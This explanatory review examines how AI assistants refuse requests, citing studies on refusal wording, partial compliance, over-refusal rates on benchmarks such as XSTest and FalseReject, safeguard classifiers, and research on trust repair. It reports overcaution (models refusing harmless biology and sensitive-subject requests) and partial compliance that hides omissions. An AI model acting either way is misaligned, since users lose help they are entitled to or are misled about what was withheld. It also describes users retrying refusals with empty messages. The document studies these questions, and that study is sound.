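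When people refuse each other's requests, they usually soften the refusal by apologising, hedging or explaining first. All of these make the speaker lose some face. A colleague who says "I'm so sorry, I'm hopeless with spreadsheets" takes the blame for not helping, while one who says "You shouldn't be asking for that" blames the person who asked.

Current models tend to refuse in ways that blame the user. When Li and colleagues sent harmful requests to 16 models, 90% of the refusals were explicit, none contained a hedge and only 3% gave an explanation before refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Models more often make up for a refusal with practical help than with an apology: 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% provided it.

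Even concern can come across as an accusation. When asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined and recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. That response is reasonable for someone who intends harm, but it treats a thriller writer as a possible attacker. Models were most sympathetic in replies about suicide and self-harm, yet around 40% of refusals on those topics still presented the request as wrong. Li and colleagues note that clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude towards people who may already be ashamed.

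Bringing back the apologies might not help much. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, found that the language of chatbot refusals tends to raise the stakes between chatbot and user, even though the refusals open apologetically.

Li and colleagues analysed replies, not users, so the idea that the wording hurts users' feelings is still mostly inference. The low vote for ethical refusals fits their account, but an experiment by Zheng and colleagues complicates it. Their template for an explained refusal included a warning that the information could enable harmful activities, which is a moral reason, yet people preferred explained refusals to bare ones on every scale. If a moral reason does feel like an accusation, a refusal with no reason seems to feel worse, perhaps because people then imagine an accusation themselves.

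### Does partial compliance please people by hiding something?

Partial compliance avoids the insult because it contains no explicit refusal. The instructions to GPT-4o prohibited any mention of refusals or limits. Zheng and colleagues say this creates an "illusion of compliance", but they recommend the strategy as a model for designers because they think it respects users while withholding dangerous details.

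Their transparency ratings are a reason for doubt. People were asked how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose. When the chatbot explains a refusal, it says openly that it has decided not to disclose something and why, whereas when it partially complies, it hides that decision. Yet people rated partial compliance 4.41 and explained refusals 4.25. The difference is too small to matter in itself, but anyone who knew what the chatbot was doing would have rated partial compliance far lower, so on this scale, at least, people were rating how open the chatbot seemed.

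A vague answer can do harm when it seems complete. Suppose a woman has deleted her late father's messages, and her phone keeps deleted messages in a folder for a few weeks before erasing them. She asks an assistant for help, and it tells her only that recovery depends on the phone, its settings and how much time has passed. She concludes that there is nothing more to know and gives up. A flat refusal would have irritated her, but she would probably have searched elsewhere that evening and found the folder in time. She trusts the assistant more than she should because she thinks its answer was the best one available.

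If she notices that the reply is empty, she may instead trust the assistant too little because she assumes it knows nothing about phones.

Hidden omissions also make it harder to tell which answers are complete. Suppose 10 replies in 100 omit something. If the assistant marks none of them, even a user who knows the overall rate knows only that any given reply has a 90% chance of being complete. If it marks all ten, she knows which questions to take elsewhere and can treat the other 90 replies as complete. The marks may well make her less satisfied, but her trust will be better calibrated.

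The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* measured how often models refused to write flyers and poems criticising governments, and warned that applications built on these models could unintentionally spread restrictions on political speech. Researchers can count open refusals and citizens can complain about them, but a bland poem that leaves out the criticism is much harder to detect.

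Defenders of partial compliance can reasonably reply that safe general information is real help. A novelist who asks about a poison may need to know that it acts slowly and mimics flu, but not the dose. Every answer also leaves things out, and a doctor who explains an operation in two minutes hasn't deceived the patient by skipping most of it. Telling people that something has been withheld can also sound like an accusation, which is why people are often vague out of politeness.

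When asked how far the chatbot had done what they wanted, participants rated partial compliance 1.34 points lower than full compliance. They evidently noticed that they had got less, even if they didn't know this was deliberate.

The disagreement depends on why people liked partial compliance. They may have liked the general information, in which case an assistant could give the same information, admit that it had left something out, and be liked almost as much. Or they may have liked not being openly refused, in which case the admission would make them like the answer less. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group got the partial answer together with a plain statement that details were missing. Redirection was open about refusing, but it also gave people less, since it typically offered related information without supplying much of it.

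In Pasch's vote data, with other features of the replies held constant, an answer with an ethical caveat had a win rate about 7 points lower than an ordinary answer, while an ethical refusal had a win rate 37 points lower. People will apparently accept a stated concern if they also get real help. Many of the answers with caveats left nothing out, though. In one of Pasch's examples, the model said that it didn't encourage gambling and then gave the betting formula. Admitting to a gap would presumably lower the win rate by more than 7 points.

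In a simple, direct test, researchers could give two groups the same partial answer, add "I have left out the steps" for one group, and then ask everyone how complete the answer was and whether they would look elsewhere. If the added sentence made people much better at spotting the gap and only slightly less satisfied, there would be little excuse for omitting it.

### What developers train and ask for

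Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and found that they rarely complied in part. The team used 45 harmless-sounding questions of its own and another 440 that sounded harmful, asking each with no stated motive, with a benign one and with a malicious one. GPT-4 models tended to refuse directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect the user. Newer models have replaced nearly all of these, but Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in a more recent set, where only 4% of replies gave part of what the user had asked for, with or without a notice that the rest was missing.

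One cause may be the reward models used in training, which score possible replies so that the assistant learns to produce the high-scoring ones. Zheng and colleagues tested five of them, along with GPT-4o acting as a judge. Partial compliance was often the lowest-scoring kind of refusal, and several of the scorers ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious. But two ranked full compliance highest for the harmful-sounding questions, whatever the motive. Pasch's follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals.

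Researchers often describe this as a failure to reflect what users want. But users' ratings are a poor guide to what an assistant should withhold, since people liked full compliance best even when their motive was malicious. If people can't tell when something is missing, their ratings are also a poor guide to how open an assistant should be about withholding it, and training on the ratings alone would favour the replies that hid the omission best.

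In 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed safe completion as an alternative to refusing outright. As Li and colleagues describe it, the model tries to meet the user's underlying need without supplying harmful details. They count the 39% of refusals that provided some other help as examples of this approach. Most of those models also said clearly that they were declining, so a model can be both helpful and open. But safe completion doesn't guarantee openness, because an answer about household chemicals can leave out some reactions without saying so and still be safe.

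OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a version since replaced, opens with the aims behind its rules, which include being useful, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A user who suspects that a refusal partly serves the company may therefore be right. In that case, an assistant that says only that the request is unethical has not fully explained why it declined.

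*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its models, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Claude must not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it is its best, which the constitution calls deceptive sandbagging. Claude may keep its reasons to itself when that seems prudent, but it should be "transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes this passage on declining and calls it a good rule for people too.

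This rule permits the kind of refusal that people like least, such as "I can't help with that", because it is open about not helping. But in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, adding a reason raised satisfaction from 2.07 to 2.84 and transparency from 2.72 to 4.25. The rule forbids the kind of refusal they liked most, a deliberately vague reply, at least when the assistant passes it off as its best effort. The vague reply about deleted messages would break the rule, but it would be acceptable if it ended with "I'm not going to give the steps", even without a reason.

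## What happens when refusals repeat

Most experiments on refusals measure how people react to each one separately. Someone who uses an assistant every day gets refusals mixed with good and wrong answers, and the mixture could gradually lower their opinion of the assistant even if no single refusal does. Nahar and colleagues tested this by varying how many refusals people received.

### None, two or four refusals in 18 replies

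The study's 599 participants, all in the United States, each clicked through 18 ready-made questions, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it and whether lawyers may lie for their clients. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false answer to each question. Participants in one group saw no refusals, those in two groups saw two, and those in the other two groups saw four, at random points in the session. Some groups saw only a statement that the system was unable to answer. Others also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining answers were true and half were false.

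Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. These are the averages, with a last column that combines the other three in the proportions each group saw:

| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals | All 18 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | n/a | 3.38 |
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
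| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that giving a reason makes an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for frequent ones.

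Repeating the same reasons may explain part of this. People who received two refusals saw each of the two reasons once, while people who received four saw each reason twice. "I found conflicting information" may sound considered the first time and like a stock phrase the second. An experiment with four different reasons could separate the effect of frequent refusals from the effect of seeing the same reason again.

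Refusals without a reason scored the same whether people met two or four, but their average of 1.23 was already so close to the scale's minimum of 1 that it could barely have dropped even if people minded the extra refusals. Refusals with a reason scored high enough to leave room for a drop, and they scored half a point lower when there were more of them.

Participants preferred false answers to refusals, but many evidently thought the false answers might be right. On average, they rated the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for true ones, so they had some doubts. They didn't rate the answers again after learning which were false, so the ratings don't show whether they would prefer an answer they knew was false to a refusal.

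### Need for cognitive closure

People differ in how much an unanswered question bothers them. Psychologists call the desire for a definite answer and the accompanying dislike of ambiguity the need for cognitive closure. People with a high need tend to look at less information before deciding and to resist new information afterwards. Nahar and colleagues measured this need by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain".

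At the end of the session, participants gave the system the overall rating described earlier, which combines trust, liking and usefulness. The researchers estimated that people whose need for closure was one standard deviation above average would give the system that never refused 3.64 out of 5 and the systems that refused an average of 3.23. For people one standard deviation below average, the estimates were 3.06 for the system that never refused and 3.30 for those that did, though this difference was not statistically significant. The similar ratings for the whole sample may therefore combine two groups with opposite preferences.

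People with a high need for closure most favoured an assistant that always answers, but they were no more dissatisfied than others with individual refusals. Their dislike appeared only when they judged the system as a whole. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure.

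### How much the unchanged overall rating proves

For someone with an average need for closure, the estimated overall ratings ranged only from 3.21 to 3.35 across the five groups. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. This interval rules out a large drop in the average rating, but not a drop of a quarter of a point. Even a drop that small could matter if it happened again the next week, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

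The median participant finished in under 17 minutes. Participants didn't need the answers for anything, and they couldn't rephrase a question or try another assistant. A paid participant who doesn't find out about washing chicken can just move on, but a person who wants to know whether a rash needs a doctor loses something when an assistant declines to answer.

The random order also spread the refusals across unrelated subjects. In everyday use, refusals often come together, because someone with a question about tax usually has several. And because each participant saw a different order, the researchers couldn't examine how a refusal affected the rating of the next answer.

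All the refusals in this experiment were about missing or conflicting information. None cited a policy or suggested that the question was improper, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to an assistant that repeatedly treats their requests as suspect. It does suggest that a few admissions of ignorance in a short session won't ruin most people's opinion of an assistant, and it offers little support for making an assistant guess to keep users' trust.

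### Recovery after one refusal

In the firefighting game described earlier, hearing why the robot declined to help did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. But players who heard the reason regained nearly all the trust they had lost, while those who heard only "I'm busy" regained about half.

Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and weigh the reason later. But some of the recovered trust may have come from the robot keeping its word. It said that it couldn't come "right now" and had to help someone else "first", which implied that it would come afterwards, and it did.

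The players met only one refusal, but their ratings show why the time between refusals could matter. By the end of the game, ratings had nearly recovered among players who had heard the reason but were well below their original level among the others, so the two groups would have faced a second refusal at that point from different starting levels. A second explanation might not have worked as well as the first, since repeated reasons had only a weak effect in the question-answering experiment.

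Players also had no alternative to the robot for putting out some of the fires, so they kept calling it and saw it help. Someone whose AI assistant refuses a request can stop using it, and then they won't see later successes that could restore their trust.

### How often current assistants refuse harmless requests

Developers and researchers measure over-refusal by sending an assistant harmless requests and counting how many it declines. The rate depends heavily on which requests they choose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports refusal rates for harmless questions on sensitive subjects in seven languages. In the company's app, Fable 5.1 declined 0.34% of them, Claude Opus 5 declined 0.47% and Claude Sonnet 5 declined 1.54%.

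*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several public tests. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set that is much harder for models to recognise as harmless. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biology research, the models tested refused 20.0% of legitimate research requests overall and complied only in part with another 18.0%.

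Someone who makes ten requests a day makes 3,650 a year. The table shows how many refusals they would get in that year if all their requests resembled those in a given test, and how many if only one in twenty did.

| Test | Refusal rate | Refusals a year, all requests similar | Refusals a year, one in twenty similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 | 0.34% | 12 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive subjects, Sonnet 5 | 1.54% | 56 | 3 |
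| XSTest, six models | 0.4–2.8% | 15–102 | 1–5 |
| FalseReject, six models | 15.2–45.2% | 555–1,650 | 28–82 |
| Biology research | 20.0% | 730 | 37 |

Most people ask mainly about emails, recipes and spreadsheets, so the last column is closer to ordinary use, though even one request in twenty may be too many. At Fable 5.1's rate, a user with that mix would have a 46% chance of getting at least one over-refusal in a year. A biologist who used an average model from the research test for all her work would get two a day.

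By comparison, Nahar and colleagues chose refusal rates of 11% and 22%, which would mean about 406 and 811 refusals a year. Their participants' experience was therefore much closer to the biologist's than to the ordinary user's, except that the refusals in the experiment were due to a lack of knowledge.

These tests can also miss refusals that users see. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a refusal can come from a filter that stops the request, the model itself, or another filter that checks the finished answer. Anthropic ran its test without the extra safeguards that are normally used with the model, so the figures mainly cover the model's own refusals. A product's instructions also affect refusals. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests without the app's instructions, so people who use the same model through different products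 may see different refusal rates.

Some filters pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed questions on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The company said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. At that rate, someone with one session a day would get answers from the weaker model in up to 18 sessions a year.

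An average of 5% can hide large differences between users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 switch to the weaker model on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the safeguards blocked nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A novelist and a security engineer using the same assistant could reasonably have formed opposite opinions of it.

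### Refusals as false alarms

People stop reacting to a smoke detector that goes off whenever they make toast. Researchers who study alarms distinguish between responding when an alarm sounds and carrying on without checking when it is silent. False alarms mainly make people less likely to respond, while missed dangers mainly make them less willing to rely on silence. One behaviour can change without the other. Users of Chung and Yang's threat detector, for example, should have trusted its all-clears more than its alarms, because the all-clears were nearly always right and most of the alarms were false.

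An over-refusal resembles a false alarm because the assistant signals a danger, or a gap in its knowledge, that isn't there, while an answer it should have withheld resembles a missed danger. If the comparison holds, over-refusals should make users take refusals less seriously without making them doubt the answers they get. Nahar and colleagues found that refusals didn't change how accurate people thought the other answers were, which fits the second prediction. They didn't test whether people took later refusals less seriously.

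The comparison also helps explain why so many safety refusals are mistakes. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and an assistant refuses every harmful request and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it refuses one that is harmful and about five that are harmless, so about five in six refusals are mistakes. For someone who never asks for anything harmful, every safety refusal is a mistake, however rare refusals are.

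People who design safeguards, like people who design alarms, have to choose how sensitive to make them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company deliberately set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, to block almost all biology questions at launch. It accepted many false alarms because missing a request for help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifiers to recognise harmless questions better and narrowed the safety margin. In its tests, biology questions then went to a weaker model about 85% less often.

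Designers who only make a classifier less sensitive reduce false alarms but let more dangerous requests through. They can reduce both kinds of error by making the classifier better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. A user sees fewer refusals either way and can't tell which change the designers made.

Some models can't yet tell harmless requests from risky ones. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate biology requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. Its refusals were no evidence that a biology question was risky, so a researcher had good reason to disregard the implied warning. Across all the models tested, though, refusals became more common as the risk rose.

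Unlike a false alarm, a mistaken refusal withholds help. Someone who knows a smoke alarm is false can ignore it and go on cooking, because the alarm only provides information. A user who is sure a refusal is mistaken still has no answer.

Some mistaken refusals are also easier for users to recognise than others. Someone who asks about poisonous mushrooms because her dog has eaten one knows her own purpose, so she can tell at once that a safety refusal is mistaken. If the assistant instead says it doesn't know the answer, she can't tell whether it would have answered correctly. Mistaken refusals should therefore reduce users' trust in safety refusals faster than their trust in admissions of ignorance.

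A smoke alarm protects the people in the building, who want it to work, but many safety refusals protect other people from the user. A user who means harm will try to get around a correct refusal as readily as a mistaken one, so earlier mistakes aren't always the reason users ignore refusals.

Unlike a smoke alarm, an assistant can also ask a question. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted it to do so before refusing: "Ask what somebody means." Another said that the safeguards seemed designed for people with bad intentions and missed the chance to work with everybody else. A question gives an honest user the chance to prevent a mistaken refusal, although a dishonest user can lie.

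### Trying again

Retrying a refused request is the closest that users of assistants come to ignoring an alarm. Kireyev examined the messages people sent after a refusal in one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, which he had selected for risky requests. Of these messages, 41% were empty. Sending an empty message made the model reply again, often with what it had just refused to give. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated the request or pushed it further. In total, about 87% of the messages after a refusal were either attempts to get past it or empty messages that had much the same effect.

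Those users were unusual, since empty messages made up at most 5.5% of the messages after a refusal in each of the other sets. The people in these logs were also often enthusiasts testing the models. The users who retried most probably also met the most refusals, so the logs can't show whether repeated refusals taught them to retry.

A user can easily learn that retrying works, because refusals are partly random. Retrying does little harm when the assistant has misread an innocent question about painkillers, but it's riskier when the assistant has declined because it doesn't know the answer. Suppose an assistant says it doesn't know some fact 80% of the time and guesses the other 20%. Someone who asks up to five times has a 67% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.8⁵), and that answer will be a guess. People who have learned from safety refusals to try again may do the same when the assistant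 says "I don't know", and end up trusting a guess.

### Leaving, switching and giving up on a topic

Other users stop writing after a refusal. Kireyev found that refusals made people less likely to send another message in about half of the cases he could measure well. With GPT-4o, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points among general users, but by 2.9 points in a group of conversations chosen for risky requests. With a GPT-4 model from November 2023, short refusals reduced it by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, which fits the low ratings that people give to a bare "no". These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how many users a current assistant would lose.

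A company that compares refused users with everyone else will overestimate how much refusals drive users away, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early even when they get an answer. For one small model, Koala-13b, people who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the gap shrank to about 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

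The logs cover single conversations, so they don't record whether someone switched to another assistant or came back the next day. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues that covered longer periods. Among customers who abandoned the chatbot for good, about 45% did so after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer, which suggests that some people give up quickly. But those failures included much more than refusals, and the figures describe only people who left. If most of those who stayed had also met three failures or fewer, the failures may not have been what drove the others away.

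Switching assistants can improve a user's results, as it would for a biologist whose assistant refuses questions about her subject. It can also make them worse, because refusals are easier to notice than errors, and a user who chooses the assistant with the fewest refusals may be choosing one that guesses more often than the others.

It is often reasonable for a user to give up on a topic after very few refusals. Suppose an assistant refuses 60% of questions on a few blocked topics and 0.5% of questions on all others, and a user thinks there is a 2% chance that tax is blocked. A refusal is 120 times as likely if the topic is blocked, so one refusal should raise the user's estimate to 71%, and a second should raise it to 99.7%. These numbers are invented, and the second increase is that large only if each refusal is independent of the last. In practice, two refusals of nearly the same question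 are weaker evidence than two refusals of different questions.

A user can draw too broad a lesson from a refusal. For example, she might stop using the assistant for letters to her landlord because it once declined to interpret a tax rule.

She can also apply it for too long and miss an improvement, as people do after a run of errors. A student who stopped asking Fable 5 about biology in June 2026 would not have noticed when the safeguards changed in August. If the 85% cut applied evenly to questions the system had always blocked, a single new question would have had an 85% chance of reaching the stronger model.

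## Apology, denial and reticence between people

Good answers can gradually restore trust after a failure, but people who let someone down usually also say something about it. Much of the research on what a machine should say after a failure borrows from experiments on people, particularly two by Kim and colleagues. Both used a video of an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of getting a tax return wrong, either through ignorance or on purpose.

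### Apologising for a mistake, denying a fraud

In the first experiment, 200 students, most of them in graduate business courses, played a manager hiring a tax accountant. Kim and colleagues filmed two responses to each allegation. In one, the applicant accepted responsibility, apologised and said that it wouldn't happen again. In the other, she denied it, blamed office politics and said that the new firm need not worry. The students saw no evidence either way. They then rated her from 1 to 7:

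| Alleged cause | Response | Competence | Integrity | Would hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Ignorance | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Deliberate | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Deliberate | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

An applicant who apologises admits the fault but shows that she means to do better, while one who denies it may clear her name but gives no sign that anything will change. Reeder and Brewer argued that people treat one dishonest act as strong evidence about a person and one blunder as weak evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore expected an admission to do little harm after a mistake and a lot of harm after a fraud. The ratings for integrity and hiring fit that prediction.

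The apology didn't repair belief in her competence. When the allegation was ignorance, viewers thought her about equally competent whether she apologised (4.56) or denied it (4.46). The apology made her seem more honest, and a statistical analysis traced the effect on hiring to that. The viewers' judgement of her competence was reasonable, because remorse doesn't improve anyone's knowledge of the tax code. Viewers also answered questions about how far they would take risks with her, the measure closest to trust as a willingness to depend. Their answers showed no reliable pattern in this experiment, but did in the next one.

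In the second experiment, 444 students saw the same video and then read a ruling by the state accountancy board, which found the applicant guilty or innocent.

| Ruling | Alleged cause | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Would hire after apology | Would hire after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Ignorance | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Guilty | Deliberate | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
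| Innocent | Ignorance | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Innocent | Deliberate | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

A guilty applicant who had denied a mistake now looked like a liar, and her integrity rating was two points lower than if she had apologised. Part of that gap may come from the wording of the ruling, which used the word "malfeasance" even when the allegation was only ignorance. A guilty applicant who had denied a fraud had no further drop in her integrity rating, perhaps because viewers already thought her dishonest, but they were much less willing to hire her. The innocent applicant who had apologised for a fraud did badly too, since she had confessed to something she hadn't done.

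Later work repeated the main pattern. Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups*, found that groups who discussed the accused generally judged them more harshly than people judging alone. This difference faded when the accused had apologised for a lack of competence or denied a lack of integrity.

### Neither confirming nor denying

*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) added reticence to the comparison of apology and denial. A manager may decline to comment because he is guilty and hopes no proof will surface, or because he is innocent and is protecting a colleague's privacy or following a lawyer's advice. Since reticence gives no information about guilt, one might expect it to fall between apology and denial in how well it repairs trust.

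Ferrin and colleagues expected reticence to do as badly as the less effective of apology and denial. They drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's experiments on a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people understand a claim before deciding whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that they believe it as they understand it, and reject it only afterwards, if they have the time and the motive. Gilbert's results favoured Spinoza. If Spinoza was right, anyone who hears an accusation already half believes it and needs a reason to stop. After an alleged fraud, a denial supplies that reason. After an alleged mistake, listeners mostly want to know that the person will do better, and an apology offers that assurance. A reticent speaker gives listeners neither a reason to disbelieve the accusation nor a promise to improve.

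The first study used the same kind of interview with 102 graduate business students. The reticent applicant said that the matter was complex and should stay between her and her old firm. The second study had 241 undergraduates in Singapore and a different story, told through television news and a newspaper article. A chief executive persuaded his employees to take a 10% pay cut by offering to give up a payout of shares himself. According to anonymous sources, he received the shares anyway, because his contract made them impossible to take back. In one version he had known this when he made the offer, and in the other he hadn't. These are the ratings of integrity:

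| Accused | Alleged cause | Apology | Denial | Reticence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | Deliberate | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Job applicant | Ignorance | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Chief executive | Deliberate | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |
| Chief executive | Ignorance | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |

The applicant accused of ignorance did about as badly by staying silent as by denying it, as the theory predicts. But when the allegation was deliberate fraud, reticence fell well between denial and apology, as one would expect without Spinoza's theory of belief. Each group in that study had only 16 to 18 people. Across integrity, hiring and willingness to take risks, reticence was significantly worse than the best response in only three of six comparisons. The response hardly affected ratings of competence, so Ferrin and colleagues left them out of the later analysis.

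The larger study gives clearer evidence about honest mistakes. When the chief executive hadn't known about the contract, people were less willing to take risks with him after reticence than after an apology (3.03 against 3.70). When he had known, reticence and denial scored almost the same on that measure (2.82 and 2.83). The evidence against reticence is therefore strongest where an honest apology was possible, as it is for most of an assistant's everyday errors.

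Silence can be evidence of guilt, although Ferrin and colleagues consider it in a sense irrational and unfair to think worse of someone for declining to comment. Their participants rated the chief executive's silence as fairly legitimate, with a median of 4.33 out of 7, but still didn't trust him much. Suppose that half of the people accused of something are guilty, and that 60% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent decline to comment. Of every 40 silent people, 30 are guilty, so a listener should raise the estimated chance of guilt from 50% to 75%. If a rule forces everyone to stay silent, the chance stays at 50%. A listener therefore needs to know whether the speaker would have said the same thing if innocent.

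### Why the results conflict

Other researchers have found that denial can work despite strong evidence of guilt. For *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) had 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read about Renergi, an invented Swedish energy company whose executives were suspected of bribing foreign officials. Some students read that the allegations were unproven. Others read about hidden-camera footage of an official taking a bribe from an executive, and saw a still from it. Renergi then either apologised or dismissed the claims as groundless.

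Fuoli and colleagues expected the footage to make apology the better response. It removed denial's advantage in ratings of the company's ability and in willingness to take risks with the company, but apology did not outperform denial on any measure. Denial still produced higher ratings of integrity and slightly higher ratings of benevolence.

*Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (Brühl, Basel and Kury, 2018) describes an experiment in which 368 people judged an organisation that responded to an ethical failure with an apology, an excuse or a refusal (here, a way of answering an accusation, not declining a task). People found the apology more credible, which raised their trust, but they also held the organisation more responsible after it apologised, which lowered their trust. The net effect of an apology may therefore differ from case to case.

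The results may differ because the studies concern different kinds of failure. Fuoli and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments on company crises, which generally favoured apology, were about accidents such as plane crashes and faulty products. People may have blamed these on incompetence, in which case Kim and colleagues would also predict that apology works better. Several of those experiments also combined the apology with something else. In one, the company offered to pay its victims' medical bills, which may have improved its image more than the expression of regret did. But the difference in failures can't explain why denial still worked despite the hidden-camera footage, because bribery is deliberate.

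The strength of the evidence explains more. The next table puts together the ratings of integrity after allegations of deliberate wrongdoing.

| Experiment | Evidence of guilt | Apology | Denial | Advantage of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrin and colleagues, applicant | Hearsay | 2.22 | 4.41 | 2.19 |
| Kim and colleagues, first experiment | Hearsay | 2.73 | 4.39 | 1.66 |
| Fuoli and colleagues, weak evidence | Unproven allegations | 2.44 | 3.59 | 1.15 |
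| Ferrin and colleagues, chief executive | Anonymous sources | 2.27 | 2.81 | 0.54 |
| Fuoli and colleagues, strong evidence | Hidden-camera footage | 2.43 | 3.16 | 0.73 |
| Kim and colleagues, second experiment | Official finding of guilt | 2.63 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

Ratings after an apology hardly vary, because apologising for a fraud is itself proof of it. Ratings after a denial vary much more and mostly fall as the evidence gets stronger. The hidden camera case fits this pattern, because students rated the strength of that evidence at 4.84 out of 7 on average, so many still had room for doubt. The chief executive's case fits poorly, since the sources against him were anonymous and his denial still gained him little. The experiments also used different stories in different countries, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

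Other explanations are harder to check. Fuoli and colleagues suggest that Swedes, who tend to trust their courts, may have assumed that a lying company would soon get caught. Adding nationality to the analysis changed little, but 78% of the students were Swedish, so the study was a poor test of this explanation. Sincerity may matter too. *Denials and apologies* proposes that a response works only as far as people find it credible, and notes that few studies have measured sincerity and most of those measured it only for apologies.

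Nearly all of these experiments also measured trust only once, in strangers. Kim and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Bottom and colleagues in which admitting a breach restored cooperation better than denying it after a short series of exchanges, but worse after a long one. Using the same assistant for years doesn't exactly match either situation, but it is very different from a first interview.

### Promises and lies in a repeated game

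An apology in these videos included a promise, since the applicant said she wouldn't do it again. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated the two and followed trust over seven rounds of a game. In each round, a player could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The 262 participants thought they were playing with another student, but the experimenters had written the partner's moves in advance. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one.

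Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also got a note from their partner falsely promising to return $12. Before the third, some got a promise ("I give you my word") to return $9 every time, some got an apology, some got both and the rest got neither. This table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the share of people who passed their money. The comparison group is people who got no messages at all for the first three rows, and people who got only the two false notes for the last.

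| Messages | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |
| Earlier lies, nothing afterwards | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| Promise after earlier lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |

The promise quickly got people to trust the partner again, but its advantage had nearly gone by the sixth round, because people who had received no promise had by then seen the partner behave well. The partner did return $9 each round after the promise, so anyone who kept the $6 gave up $3 a round, and the promise brought trust up to the warranted level sooner. The same promise from a partner who meant to go on cheating would presumably have restored just as much trust in the third round.

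The apology on its own made no significant difference. The applicant's promise to improve may therefore explain part of the effect in the videos, but the comparison is less secure because Schweitzer and colleagues collected the data for the apology-only groups at a separate time.

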